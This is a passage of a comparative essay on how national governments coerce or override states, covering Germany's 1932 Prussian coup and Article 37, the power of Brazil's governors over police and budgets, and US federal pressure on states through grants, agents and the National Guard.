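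Prussia asked the constitutional court of the time, the Staatsgerichtshof, to suspend the decree. The court declined because Prussia could not yet prove serious harm. Bavaria and Baden had joined the case, since the same thing could happen to them. In its final ruling in October, the court found that Prussia had not failed in its duties, so the president had no right to coerce it. It also ruled that he could take temporary control under a separate power to restore public order. Braun's ministers could still represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, the chamber of the states, while Papen's commissioners kept control of the ministries and the police. By then Papen had replaced many of the officials and police chiefs who supported the republic.

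### The takeover of the states in 1933

Papen's coup helped Adolf Hitler greatly when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Hermann Göring took over Prussia's interior ministry and with it a police force that had already lost many republican commanders. He added tens of thousands of SA men and other nationalists as auxiliaries.

A decree issued after the Reichstag fire in February allowed the national government to take over the powers of any state that failed to keep order. Between 5 and 9 March, the Nazis used the decree against the states they did not yet govern. SA men filled the streets, and the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, cited the disorder to justify putting the police under a commissioner. A leading Bavarian politician had threatened to arrest any such commissioner at the border. But when the Bavarian government asked the army for help on 9 March, the army did not intervene,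 and the state government fell. Ten years earlier, Bavaria had been able to defy Berlin because the soldiers stationed there took its side.

On 31 March 1933 Hitler's government dissolved every state parliament except Prussia's, which voters had just elected, and refilled the seats according to the national election results. It appointed governors over the states in April and abolished their parliaments the following January, so states with their own police and long histories lost their independence in about a year.

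### What the Basic Law changed

The Allies abolished Prussia in 1947. The largest state is now North Rhine-Westphalia, with a little over a fifth of the population. No state can therefore match the national government by itself, and nobody can take control of most of the country's police by seizing one interior ministry.

The Basic Law removed the president's power to rule by emergency decree and made federal coercion of a state much harder. Under Article 37 the federal government needs the Bundesrat's consent both to act against a state and for the particular measures it plans, and the Bundesrat can withdraw that consent at any time. Bauer explains that the state must actually have failed to fulfil a duty under the Basic Law or a federal statute. The danger that it will fail does not count, so Papen's claim about public order would have been too weak. Bauer also doubts that a breach of the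 unwritten duty of loyalty is enough.

With the Bundesrat's consent, the federal government could withhold money, carry out the neglected task itself or send a commissioner to run part of the state's administration temporarily. It could also give orders to officials in every other state, which would help because it has few of its own. But most commentators agree that it could not dismiss the state's government, dissolve its parliament, use the army or cast the state's votes in the Bundesrat. A commissioner would have to work alongside ministers who were still in office and might be telling their staff to ignore him.

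There has been no real case to settle the details, so lawyers disagree about, for instance, whether the federal government could replace a state's laws. Students practise on invented cases, such as *Bundeszwang und Rededrang* (Rhades and Martini, 2024), in which a state refuses to make a local authority apply the law on benefits for asylum seekers, even after the Bundesrat has found a breach.

Bauer considers using Article 37 dangerous and would much rather see disputes negotiated or taken to court. The threat of coercion may have had some effect, but he attributes the article's disuse mainly to a habit of compromise and the wide acceptance of court rulings. He thought the article might be useful if a state abandoned that consensus and a court could not rule in time, but in 2019 he considered this extremely unlikely.

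### Saxony-Anhalt in 2026

On 6 September 2026 the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) won 43.8 per cent of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, an eastern state of about two million people. The party is officially classified there as far-right extremist, according to *AfD wins state election in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026). In October the new parliament elected an AfD member, Tobias Rausch, as its president by 48 votes to 29, according to Xinhua's *Saxony-Anhalt elects first AfD state parliament president in Germany* (2026). The AfD has fewer than 48 seats, so some members of other parties must have voted for him.

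Ulrich Siegmund, the AfD's candidate for premier of Saxony-Anhalt, is three votes short of a majority and has up to three ballots in which to win (Kissmann, *So läuft die Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt ab*, 2026). The Christian Democrats have said they will leave the chamber during the vote, which could help him if it goes to a third ballot (Deutschlandfunk, *CDU will Plenarsaal verlassen*, 2026). The parliament was due to vote on 8 December, and the result was completely open, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026).

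Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, reacted to the election by promising that his government would enforce the Basic Law in Saxony-Anhalt even under an AfD premier. He did not name Article 37, but the reference was clear. *Bundeszwang gegen ein AfD-regiertes Bundesland?*, published by the secular news service hpd, adds that an elected majority may change a state's policies within the constitution. An AfD government could appoint new police chiefs, rewrite school curricula and end the state's broadcasting treaties without breaking any federal duty.

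The most likely legal conflict concerns domestic intelligence. Each state has an office that monitors extremists and shares intelligence with the other states, and an AfD interior minister would control the office that has been monitoring the AfD. Meiertöns (2026), in *Bundeszwang im Verfassungsschutzverbund*, argues that if the party misused or restructured the office, it could violate the law in ways that would allow the federal government to intervene. Abolishing the office would be the simplest case, because a federal statute requires every state to have one. An office that stayed open but stopped monitoring certain people would be much harder to deal with. The other states could stop sending it intelligence, but they would then know less about extremists in Saxony-Anhalt.

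The federal government might not find out that a state is disobeying. It has special rights to information when a state carries out federal laws, but for everything else it depends largely on what the state publishes or chooses to send, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. Some lawyers think the duty of loyalty obliges a state to answer questions unless it has a weighty reason not to, but a state government that wanted to disobey quietly could presumably come up with such a reason.

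Schmitz (2026), in *Merz droht mit Bundeszwang*, calls federal coercion a blunt but important instrument, and the Bundesrat's voting rules support calling it blunt. Merz would need 35 votes in favour, and abstentions do not count towards them. Saxony-Anhalt has only four votes and could not block him by itself. But many states have coalition governments that usually abstain when the partners disagree, so a few hesitant small parties could stop him.

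Much would therefore depend on Saxony-Anhalt's own civil servants. Many have jobs for life, and German law requires them to object to an order they think is illegal, first to their superior and then to the next one up. If both confirm the order, they have to carry it out unless it would be a crime or violate human dignity. This protects an official who refuses to take part in serious abuse, but offers little protection to one who only thinks the minister is wrong about federal law. A minister can also transfer an uncooperative official to another post, and can send the most senior ones into early retirement without giving a reason.

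## Brazil: governors with their own police and budgets

The governors of Brazil's 26 states command most of the country's police. Voters elect the governors directly, so the president cannot dismiss them. The Federal District around Brasília also elects a governor, although the national government pays for its police.

The largest forces are the military police, who do ordinary street patrols despite their name. They have about 400,000 officers, nearly twice the size of the army. Each state also has a civil police, which investigates crimes. Article 144 of the 1988 constitution puts the military police under the governors, as Brasil de Fato noted in a report on plans to change the article. It also makes them a reserve of the army. The national government has a Federal Police for certain crimes and a Federal Highway Police, both far smaller. A president who wants to disperse a crowd in São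 Paulo must therefore get the governor's help or send soldiers.

Governors also have money of their own. States collect a sales tax that provides most of their income, and the constitution entitles them to 21.5 per cent of two large federal taxes. A reform passed in 2023 will replace the sales tax by 2033 with a tax that all states and municipalities run jointly, so governors will lose much of their freedom to offer companies tax breaks.

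Governors' influence in Congress is harder to measure. Each state elects its federal deputies from a single statewide district, where candidates of the same party compete with one another. A governor can help a candidate with a new road, an endorsement or an introduction to friendly mayors. This influence matters because Congress can amend the constitution with three-fifths of the votes in each house, without the ratification by states that the United States requires.

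### The barons of the federation

The generals who had ruled Brazil since 1964 let voters choose governors again in 1982, but Brazilians could not directly elect a president until 1989. For those seven years governors had a popular mandate that no president had. They used it to support the campaign for direct presidential elections and then to win the states a larger share of federal taxes in the new constitution.

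In a 1998 book, the political scientist Fernando Abrucio called Brazil's governors "barons of the federation." He argued that they faced almost no opposition in their own states because they controlled majorities in the state assemblies and influenced the choice of the auditors and prosecutors who were supposed to oversee them. In national politics they could block reforms that hurt their states, but they rarely agreed on an alternative because each was mainly defending his own budget.

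David Samuels, an American political scientist, explained that federal deputies listened to governors because of their own career plans. Many deputies hoped to become mayors or join a state government rather than stay in Congress for long, and a governor could help with both. Samuels also found that candidates for Congress gained more from an alliance with a popular candidate for governor than from one with a popular candidate for president.

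José Antonio Cheibub, Argelina Figueiredo and Fernando Limongi disagreed. They analysed votes in the Chamber of Deputies from 1988 to 2006 and found that a deputy's party, and whether it belonged to the president's coalition, predicted votes much better than the governor's position did. Another critic, Marta Arretche, showed that Congress had repeatedly passed laws that cost the states money or limited what they could do.

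These studies are evidence against the claim that governors controlled their deputies, but they probably understate the governors' influence, because a president who expects to lose may never put a bill to a vote. The two sides also partly describe different periods. Abrucio himself thought the governors' power had peaked by the mid-1990s, when their money ran out.

### The Minas Gerais moratorium

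Governors had long borrowed from banks their own states owned, and high inflation had helped them by eroding the value of the wages they paid. Inflation fell sharply after Brazil introduced a new currency, the real, in 1994, but interest rates stayed very high and the states' debts grew out of control. At the end of that year the central bank took over the management of São Paulo's state bank.

Under a 1997 federal law, the national treasury took over most of the states' debts, and the states agreed to repay it over up to thirty years at an interest rate of at least 6 per cent above inflation. If a state missed a payment, the treasury could take the money from the state's share of federal taxes, and then from the state's own tax revenue. Most states also sold or closed the banks they owned.

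Itamar Franco, a former president, became governor of Minas Gerais on 1 January 1999. Five days later he announced that the state would stop paying its debt to the national government for 90 days. Investors were already nervous after Russia's default the previous August, and many took the announcement as a sign that President Fernando Henrique Cardoso could not control public spending. Within ten days Brazil had to float its currency, which lost much of its value. Brazil would probably have had to devalue anyway, but Franco brought the crisis forward.

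Franco gained very little for Minas. The treasury withheld the state's federal transfers, as a contract signed by his predecessor allowed, so Minas ended up paying anyway. The state would have needed that income to hold out.

The Fiscal Responsibility Law of 2000 tightened control further by limiting what states could spend on staff and barring the national government from refinancing their debts again. Congress has since made several exceptions to the refinancing ban, which suggests that governors kept some influence over it. Minas stopped paying again in 2018, but this time it first obtained injunctions from Brazil's Supreme Court. The injunctions gave it the relief that Franco had failed to win by defiance, and it went for years without making full payments, although the debt kept growing.

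### Governors against the president in the pandemic

Covid-19 reached Brazil in February 2020. President Jair Bolsonaro compared it to a "little flu" and argued that closing businesses would do more harm than the disease. On 24 March he called in a national broadcast for schools to reopen. By then most governors had closed them, and São Paulo's governor, João Doria, had ordered non-essential shops to shut from that day. Ronaldo Caiado, the governor of Goiás and a doctor, had been an ally of Bolsonaro but broke with him over the speech.

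Bolsonaro had tried to take control of the decisions four days earlier by issuing a provisional measure, a decree that has the force of law until Congress votes on it. The measure gave national authorities more control over travel restrictions and let the president define which services were essential and had to stay open. An opposition party challenged it in a case called ADI 6341.

On 15 April the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that states and municipalities kept their own power to act against the disease. The constitution makes health a responsibility of all three levels of government and lets the states legislate on it. A majority added that the president could still list essential services if he respected the powers of the other levels of government. In a separate case in May, the court ruled that states and municipalities could restrict travel without federal permission.

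The ruling still let Bolsonaro buy vaccines, send money and set national rules, but he could not make governors reopen their states. When he declared gyms, hairdressers and beauty salons essential in May 2020, several governors announced that they would keep them closed, and he had no police of his own to send in place of theirs. He later claimed many times that the court had stopped him from managing the pandemic, and the court corrected him in a public statement in January 2021.

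The national government tried to control supplies too. It claimed ventilators that Maranhão, a poor northeastern state, had already ordered from a Brazilian company, and a Supreme Court justice had to rule that they be delivered to the state. Maranhão's governor, Flávio Dino, brought another 107 ventilators from China through Ethiopia, a route he chose partly so that nobody would seize them in transit.

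Other states managed their purchases badly. Nine northeastern states together paid about 48 million reais for 300 ventilators that never arrived. In Rio de Janeiro, Governor Wilson Witzel lost his post in 2021 after he was impeached over corruption in health contracts. The emergency powers that let governors protect people also let them spend large sums with little scrutiny.

Local leaders could also give way to local pressure. In December 2020, Amazonas ordered shops in Manaus to close as Covid-19 cases rose. Traders and workers protested, and the governor withdrew the order within days. By mid-January the city's hospitals had run out of oxygen.

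### What the local measures achieved

Lucas Silva, Dalson Figueiredo Filho and Antônio Fernandes tried to measure the effect of strict lockdowns in four state capitals in May 2020. They used the trend in deaths before each lockdown to estimate how many people would have died without it. Deaths were about 38 per cent below that estimate in São Luís, 33 per cent in Fortaleza, 22 per cent in Recife and 17 per cent in Belém. A state judge, not the governor, had ordered the lockdown in São Luís.

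These figures probably overstate how much the lockdowns did by themselves. Epidemics also slow for other reasons, such as frightened people staying home before anyone orders them to, and the study had no similar cities without lockdowns for comparison. The study still suggests that state and city governments could reduce deaths while the president campaigned against them.

Nicolás Ajzenman, Tiago Cavalcanti and Daniel Da Mata used location data from millions of mobile phones to study how people reacted when President Bolsonaro publicly dismissed the risks of Covid-19 in March 2020. Afterwards, people in places that had voted for him stayed at home less than people elsewhere. A governor could close the shops in such a town but could not easily persuade its residents to avoid one another, so the conflict weakened the measures even where Bolsonaro could not overturn them.

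### São Paulo buys a vaccine

São Paulo could do more than other states because it owned the Butantan Institute, one of Brazil's two main vaccine producers. In 2020 the institute agreed with the Chinese company Sinovac to test and produce its vaccine, CoronaVac. On 20 October the national health minister, Eduardo Pazuello, agreed to buy 46 million doses. Bolsonaro cancelled the purchase the next day, dismissing CoronaVac as Doria's Chinese vaccine.

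Doria carried on without him. The national government gave in on 7 January 2021 and signed a contract with Butantan for CoronaVac, because it had almost no other doses to start vaccinating with. The national regulator, Anvisa, authorised the vaccine on 17 January, and São Paulo vaccinated a nurse within minutes. CoronaVac accounted for most vaccinations in Brazil over the next few months.

Doria wanted to run for president and had an obvious interest in looking better than Bolsonaro. His government announced that the vaccine was 78 per cent effective, then five days later gave the overall figure as just over 50 per cent. But millions of people also got a vaccine earlier because of his rivalry with Bolsonaro. Most other states had no laboratory and could only have bought doses from companies that preferred to deal with national governments.

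### Police who answer to a governor

State police can limit a president much more directly. On 30 October 2022, the day Bolsonaro lost the presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the Federal Highway Police stopped hundreds of buses carrying voters, many of them in the northeast, where Lula was strongest. The electoral court had forbidden operations that interfered with voters' transport. Bolsonaro's supporters then blocked highways across the country, and the same police were slow to clear the roads.

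Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes responded by authorising the states' military police to clear federal roads as well as state roads. The governors of São Paulo and Minas Gerais sent officers, although both had supported Bolsonaro in the election. A president with a single national police force could have left the roads blocked for much longer.

Governors legally command their own police, but they cannot always count on them, especially if the officers feel closer to the president. In February 2020, military police in the northeastern state of Ceará mutinied over pay, and masked officers occupied barracks and made shopkeepers close. Senator Cid Gomes was shot when he drove a digger at a barracks the mutineers held. Many of the officers admired Bolsonaro, who sent soldiers to patrol the streets but avoided condemning the mutiny.

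The state police forces that cleared the roads in 2022 are also responsible for most of the more than 6,000 killings by Brazilian police each year. In October 2025, Rio de Janeiro's state police raided two groups of favelas, the city's poor hillside neighbourhoods, in the deadliest police operation in Brazil's history. About 120 people died, including several officers, and polls found that most of the city's residents approved of the raid. Local elections do little to restrain police violence when most voters support it and the victims come mainly from poor neighbourhoods.

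### The federal intervention in Rio

The constitution lets the president intervene in a state by decree for a few reasons, including a serious breakdown of public order. The decree takes effect immediately and goes to Congress within 24 hours, whereas a German chancellor would need the Bundesrat's consent first. Michel Temer was the first president to use this power under the 1988 constitution, when he took over public security in Rio de Janeiro in February 2018.

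Rio's governor, Luiz Fernando Pezão, did not object. His state was nearly bankrupt and had been paying its police late. Walter Braga Netto, an army general, took command of the police, firefighters and prisons until the end of the year, while Pezão kept the rest of the government. Temer may also have wanted to avoid losing a vote on a constitutional amendment on pensions. He lacked the votes to pass it, and the constitution forbids amendments during an intervention.

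In March, gunmen killed Marielle Franco, a city councillor who was helping to monitor the intervention, and her driver, Anderson Gomes. Two former members of the state's military police later confessed, and a jury convicted them in 2024.

Homicides in Rio de Janeiro state fell slightly in 2018, but the police killed more than 1,500 people, about a third more than in the previous year. National command clearly did not make the police less violent, though it may not have caused the increase, since police killings had been rising for several years and rose again in 2019, when a governor was back in charge.

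### The suspension of the Federal District's governor

On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, hoping to provoke a military coup. The Federal District's police had escorted the marchers towards the buildings and at first did little to stop them. The district's new head of security, Anderson Torres, who had been Bolsonaro's justice minister, was in Florida at the time.

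Lula took over the district's public security that afternoon, and Congress approved his decree within two days. That night, Moraes suspended the governor, Ibaneis Rocha, for 90 days, arguing that the police could not have failed so badly without the consent of those in charge. Nine of the court's eleven justices upheld the suspension. Moraes let Rocha return in March, before the 90 days were over, and closed the investigation against him in 2025 at the chief prosecutor's request.

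The suspension is harder to defend than the intervention. By the time Moraes acted, Lula's decree had already taken control of the police from Rocha, so removing him did little to make the capital safer. A judge could reasonably have feared that night that Rocha would obstruct the investigation or that more attacks would follow. Still, one justice removed an elected governor from office for two months without a criminal charge, and the investigation never led to one.

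### The public security amendment

Brazil's criminal gangs operate across state borders, but its police forces mostly do not. Temer's government tried to link the police forces in 2018 with a law that created a Unified Public Security System (Susp). The system never became established, according to Jornal de Brasília's *PEC da Segurança traz avanços, e desafio é tirá-los do papel* (2026).

In October 2024 Lula showed the governors a plan to write Susp into the constitution and widen the powers of the two federal police forces. Caiado called it a "usurpation of power", O Popular reported. Lula's justice minister, Ricardo Lewandowski, replied that some governors still thought of their states as sovereign, as under the 1891 constitution, though the current one gives them only limited autonomy. Congresso em Foco named Caiado and Romeu Zema of Minas Gerais as the leading opponents. Both had presidential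 ambitions, but their complaint was more than campaigning. Lewandowski himself, as a Supreme Court justice in 2020, had ruled that states could buy vaccines if the national government failed to provide them.

When Lula delivered the proposal to Congress in April 2025, he insisted that it did not affect the states' autonomy, according to Brasil de Fato. The governors of the south and southeast still demanded autonomy for state police and a full part in the debate, arguing that they were the ones who ran the police and prisons. They made these demands in the *Carta do Rio de Janeiro*, a joint letter from their consortium, Cosud. They were open to working together, and in the same letter they called for links between the states' own biometric databases.

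São Paulo's security secretary, Derrite (2025), told deputies that the plan gave the federal government more powers without giving the states more money, and that states would have to follow federal policy to get security funds. He wanted the funds to support any project within a state's constitutional duties. Minas Gerais's experience in 1999 had shown how much a state can lose once the national government controls its income, so the conditions on funding were a more serious worry than the loss of formal command.

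The Chamber of Deputies rewrote the proposal. In *Parecer Preliminar de Plenário à Proposta de Emenda à Constituição nº 18*, the rapporteur, opposition deputy Mendonça Filho (2026), called the government's version both too timid and too centralising. The government had wanted to amend the article that lists the national government's exclusive tasks, but his draft left that article unchanged. It kept state police under the governors and protected the investigative powers of state forces. It also let the Federal Highway Police help a state's police at the governor's request, but the national government could use the highway police to guard federal property without asking the governor.

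The Chamber approved the new text on 4 March 2026 by 487 votes to 15 in the first round and 461 to 14 in the second, Correio da Manhã (2026) reported. The Senate did not vote until after the October elections. Lula won the runoff against Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, by 51.78 per cent to 48.22 with nearly all votes counted, according to *Lula Leads Split Brazil, 99.9% Counted* (Santos, 2026). Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled, citing a late decision to extend voting by two hours (*Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results*, PBS News, 2026).

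Nine days after that result, the Senate passed the amendment with no votes against. Senators argued mostly about whether to lower the age of criminal responsibility, and they voted 38 to 36 to separate that question from the amendment, according to Senado Federal's *Senado aprova PEC da Segurança Pública sem redução da maioridade penal* (2026). Congress promulgated the text as Constitutional Amendment 142 on 3 December 2026, and it took effect immediately (Câmara dos Deputados' *Promulgada emenda constitucional que fortalece a segurança pública*). Lula created a Ministry of Public Security the same day, to be led by his vice-president, Geraldo Alckmin.

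The unanimous vote suggests that the governors had already won, in the Chamber, most of what they wanted. The Senate's president, Davi Alcolumbre, said that the states would keep command of public security (León, 2026, *Congresso promulga Emenda com novo pacto federativo para a segurança*). The Federal Police could already investigate some crimes that crossed state lines, but the constitution now explicitly mentions criminal organisations and private militias. That could matter because many militias include serving or former state police officers, whom their colleagues may be reluctant to investigate. The Federal Highway Police, whose conduct in 2022 alarmed Lula's supporters, gains authority over railways and waterways.

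Half the money in the national security and prison funds, excluding what the federal prison police need, must now go to states and municipalities. This guaranteed share should make it harder for a president to withhold money from a hostile state. But a government secretary, Chico Lucas, said in November that state plans would have to follow national guidelines and that funding might depend on results, according to Jornal de Brasília's *PEC da Segurança não é bala de prata* (2026). Derrite's worry therefore still applies, though less strongly. Guidelines that tell a state whom to arrest would limit its independence far more than guidelines that require it to report its killings honestly.

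Some critics think the governors gave up too much. Gordon (2026), in *Menos Brasil, mais Brasília*, argued that the amendment disarms the states while a fiscal package impoverishes them, and that both are part of the same operation. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the amendment's text, which leaves some 400,000 military police under the governors. The claim that the fiscal package impoverishes the states is more plausible.

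The governors may eventually face more competition from cities than from Brasília. The amendment lets cities create their own police to patrol the streets, a job that municipal guards already do in many places. Under Mendonça Filho's draft, a state council would have to accredit these forces using national standards. If a hostile governor refused to help, a president might get officers from a friendly mayor instead.

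## How national governments overcome local refusal

When a governor or mayor refuses to help, a national government can withhold money, send its own forces, prosecute the official or put someone else in the post. The Trump administration has used the first three of these methods against American states and cities since 2025, but it cannot replace their elected leaders. The governments of Russia and Turkey have that power and often use it.

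In *Agonistic Federalism*, the law professors Aziz Huq and Zachary Clopton use the title phrase to describe the American conflict. They define it as an unrestrained contest, driven by partisan hostility, in which each side wants the power to decide and not just a particular policy. They identify three federal methods: the administration cuts off grants that states depend on, withdraws services that states cannot easily provide themselves, and treats policy disagreements as crimes.

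Huq and Clopton found that states had so far responded with lawsuits and not with lawless measures of their own, though both doubt this will last. The withdrawal of services fits their account less well, as they partly acknowledge. Cuts to the National Weather Service left offices in Kentucky without enough staff for round-the-clock cover when tornadoes struck in May 2025. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, denied requests for aid from West Virginia and Arkansas, though Arkansas later won a reversal. All three states had voted for Trump. Grants are much better suited than weather forecasts to punishing refusal, because a government can more easily take them from one state and leave them with another.

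### Conditions on federal money

Congress may pay a state to change its laws, though it may not order the change. In 1984 it told states to raise the drinking age to 21 or lose 5 per cent of their federal highway money. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost by seven votes to two in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the spending must serve the general welfare, and that the condition must be clear, relate to the purpose of the money, and not require the state to violate the Constitution. He added that a large enough penalty could turn pressure into compulsion, but South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one per cent of its budget. By 1988 every state had raised its drinking age.

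The Supreme Court first found that a federal funding condition compelled states in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act had expanded Medicaid, the health programme for poor people that Washington and the states fund together. A state that refused to join the expansion could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including the money for patients it already covered. That money typically made up more than a tenth of the state's budget. Seven justices held that Congress could not threaten funding for the old programme to make states accept the new one. Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". The Court has never said at what point between half a per cent and a tenth of a state's budget a threatened loss becomes compulsion.

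The federal government could still offer money for the expansion itself, and it paid at least 90 per cent of the cost. Ten states had not accepted by 2025, so even a very generous offer can fail if a state's leaders dislike the policy enough.

Congress wrote the conditions in both of those cases. The Trump administration has mostly added its own conditions to money Congress had already approved, and this has been its main weakness in court.

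In June 2026 FEMA announced new conditions for the Homeland Security Grant Program, which gives states and cities about $1 billion a year to prepare for terrorism and other threats. States would have to use paper ballots, recount 5 per cent of them by hand, and check the citizenship of every registered voter and election worker in a federal database called SAVE. A state that refused would lose at least 20 per cent of its grant, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Raoul Files Lawsuit Challenging Unlawful Conditions on Federal Counterterrorism Funding*, 2026). Checking every voter in SAVE means sending the whole voter roll to the Department of Homeland Security, so the administration was using the grant to seek much the same data that the Justice Department was failing to obtain in court.

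Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia sued in Rhode Island on 23 July, challenging the election conditions, a demand for help with immigration enforcement, and a clause that would let FEMA end a grant whenever it no longer served the "national interest". Arizona and North Carolina joined the case but not the immigration claims. The plaintiffs stood to lose at least $148 million under the election conditions, according to Votebeat's *Democratic states, leaders sue Trump administration for conditioning grant money* (2026). A FEMA spokesperson called the conditions common-sense steps and said that election security is national security. Vermont's secretary of state, Sarah Copeland Hanzas, asked why a government worried about attacks on elections would cut the money for preventing them. This is a general problem with withholding grants, because the government has to damage a programme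 it supports.

The court had granted the states no relief by 28 September, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Federal Emergency Management Agency*. But that day Judge Amir Ali, in Washington, ruled against the election conditions in a separate case, which Nashville, Columbus and two Texas counties had brought over about $200 million. He found that Congress had created the grants to prepare for terrorism, and that FEMA probably had no authority to demand election reforms that the recipients would have to pay for themselves (Knutson, 2026, *Judge strikes down Trump’s bid to cut states’ anti-terror funds*). His reasoning should also help the states in their case.

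The administration has lost most of these cases but continues to attach immigration conditions to grants. The 2025 ruling against such conditions on disaster money covered nearly $2 billion, according to IPM Newsroom's *Illinois, 20 other states win suit on disaster relief funding*. Another judge ordered the government to restore homeland security money it had cut from states it considered uncooperative. Yet in October 2026 twenty states told the Rhode Island court that the administration was still tying grants to help with immigration enforcement despite permanent orders against it (Law360's *States Say DHS Tying Grants To Immigration Agenda, Again*). A month later a judge there permanently barred similar conditions on public safety grants (Law360's *DOJ Can't Tie State Grants To Immigration Enforcement*).

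Repeating an unlawful demand can still work, because even a state that expects to win its money back has to pay its staff in the meantime. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the administration froze or cancelled about $27.2 billion meant for Democratic-leaning states and $739 million meant for Republican-leaning ones, by the count that Huq and Clopton cite. Maine held out against a smaller threat, when the Department of Agriculture stopped money for feeding poor children because the state let transgender girls compete in girls' sports. A judge ordered the money restored, and in May 2025 the department settled without any change in Maine's policy. Maine had a good legal case and a governor who wanted the fight, but a small town that depends on one federal grant may have neither.

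### Federal agents in Minnesota

A national government that cannot get help from local police can send its own officers, and in the United States it can do so without anyone's permission. In December 2025 the Department of Homeland Security began an immigration operation in Minneapolis and St Paul, where the police take no part in civil immigration enforcement. At its peak the operation had about 3,000 agents, roughly five for every Minneapolis police officer.

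The agents came from all over the country and did not know the area. Residents followed them in cars, filmed them, and blew whistles to warn neighbours. On 7 January 2026 an ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car, and on 24 January Border Patrol agents killed Alex Pretti, a nurse who had been filming them. Both were US citizens. *Agonistic Federalism* recounts that federal officials quickly called each of them a domestic terrorist, apparently without evidence, and then kept Minnesota's investigators out of both cases.

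On the day Pretti died, Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to Governor Tim Walz, asking Minnesota to help restore order by repealing its sanctuary policies, sharing its Medicaid and food aid records, and giving the Justice Department its voter roll. Minnesota's secretary of state refused to hand over the roll. The state had already sued to stop the operation, and its lawyers cited the letter as proof that the federal government was using armed agents to extract concessions it could not lawfully order.

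On 31 January, Judge Katherine Menendez declined to stop the operation. She accepted that it was doing serious harm, but she found no precedent for deciding when the enforcement of federal law by federal agents becomes unlawful coercion of a state. *Printz* bars the federal government from conscripting a city's police, but it leaves a gap, because the government may still put pressure on the city to cooperate by sending in large numbers of its own agents.

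The administration could not sustain the operation for long. After Pretti's death, Trump sent Tom Homan to take charge, and on 12 February Homan announced that the surge was ending. The department counted about 4,000 arrests, little more than one per agent at the peak. Homan credited county jails with agreeing to cooperate more, although the state's prisons had been handing people over to ICE all along. Congressional Democrats refused to fund the department without new limits on its agents, and its funding lapsed on 14 February.

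The operation achieved part of its purpose, since the government deported many of the people it arrested. But it used about a quarter as many agents as ICE has deportation officers nationwide, in a state with fairly few immigrants. The government could not have run operations of that size in every uncooperative state at once.

### Control of the National Guard

Soldiers could make up for the shortage of agents. Each state has a National Guard of mostly part-time soldiers, whom the governor commands until the president calls them into federal service. The law that Trump used allows this when there is an invasion, a rebellion or a danger of rebellion, or when the president "is unable with the regular forces to execute the laws".

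On 7 June 2025 Trump responded to protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids by calling up 2,000 members of the California National Guard over Governor Gavin Newsom's objections. He soon added 2,000 more and sent 700 Marines. A judge ruled against the call-up on 12 June, but a week later the Ninth Circuit appeals court let it continue. In October Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois National Guard and sent members of the Texas Guard to Chicago, with the Texas governor's support.

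In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the Supreme Court refused on 23 December to allow the Chicago deployment. The order depended on the meaning of "regular forces", which the administration took to be civilian agents such as those of ICE. The majority concluded that the term probably means the regular military, so a president who wants to call up the Guard because he is "unable" to enforce the law must be unable to do so with the army. Because the Posse Comitatus Act generally forbids the army to enforce civilian law, the president first needs special authority to use soldiers for that purpose, and the administration had not named any.

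Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the Court had revived this argument after Illinois gave it up in the lower courts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result, warned that the order might lead presidents to use the regular military more. He also noted that it did not address the Insurrection Act. That law, which President Eisenhower used at Little Rock, lets a president send soldiers to enforce federal law without a governor's consent. Trump threatened to use it in Minneapolis in January 2026, and the Pentagon put about 1,500 soldiers on standby, but he did not send them.

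On 23 October 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled that the Los Angeles call-up had probably been illegal too. It held that Trump's claim of a rebellion was not even a "colorable assessment", according to a statement from Newsom's office, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026). The ruling limits how far judges must defer to a president who claims an emergency. But it had little immediate effect because the deployment had ended months earlier, as Somin (2026) pointed out in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*. Unlike in New Jersey's lawsuit, where delay had helped the state, the delay here helped the president because his soldiers were already on the streets.

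Deployments lasted longer where no governor opposed them. Tennessee's and Louisiana's governors welcomed troops in Memphis and New Orleans, though a state judge ruled against the Memphis deployment. Washington, D.C., has no governor, and the president commands its National Guard. An appeals court let the troops there stay after a judge found their deployment probably unlawful, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago*. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the 2025 deployments, excluding New Orleans, had cost nearly $500 million by the end of that year. Most of the soldiers guarded buildings or patrolled public places and could not have done the work of detectives or jailers.

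### Arrests and prosecutions

Prosecuting one official takes far fewer resources than occupying a city, and it may frighten many other officials. In January 2025 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to consider charges against state and local officials who obstructed immigration enforcement. It soon singled out Derek Osborne, the sheriff of Tompkins County, New York, whose jail had released a Mexican man wanted by federal agents.

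In May 2025 federal agents arrested Ras Baraka, the mayor of Newark, outside an immigration detention centre, but prosecutors dropped the trespassing charge ten days later. In June agents arrested Brad Lander, New York City's comptroller, as he accompanied an immigrant at a Manhattan courthouse. They released him within hours.

The government did better against Hannah Dugan, a state judge in Milwaukee. In April 2025 agents came to her courthouse to arrest a man appearing before her. Prosecutors said she sent the agents to another judge's office and let the man leave by a side door. Agents caught him outside. They later arrested Dugan in public, which Huq and Clopton consider a break with normal practice for a judge with no criminal record. In December a jury convicted her of obstruction, which goes well beyond refusing to help, but acquitted her of hiding the man. She resigned soon afterwards.

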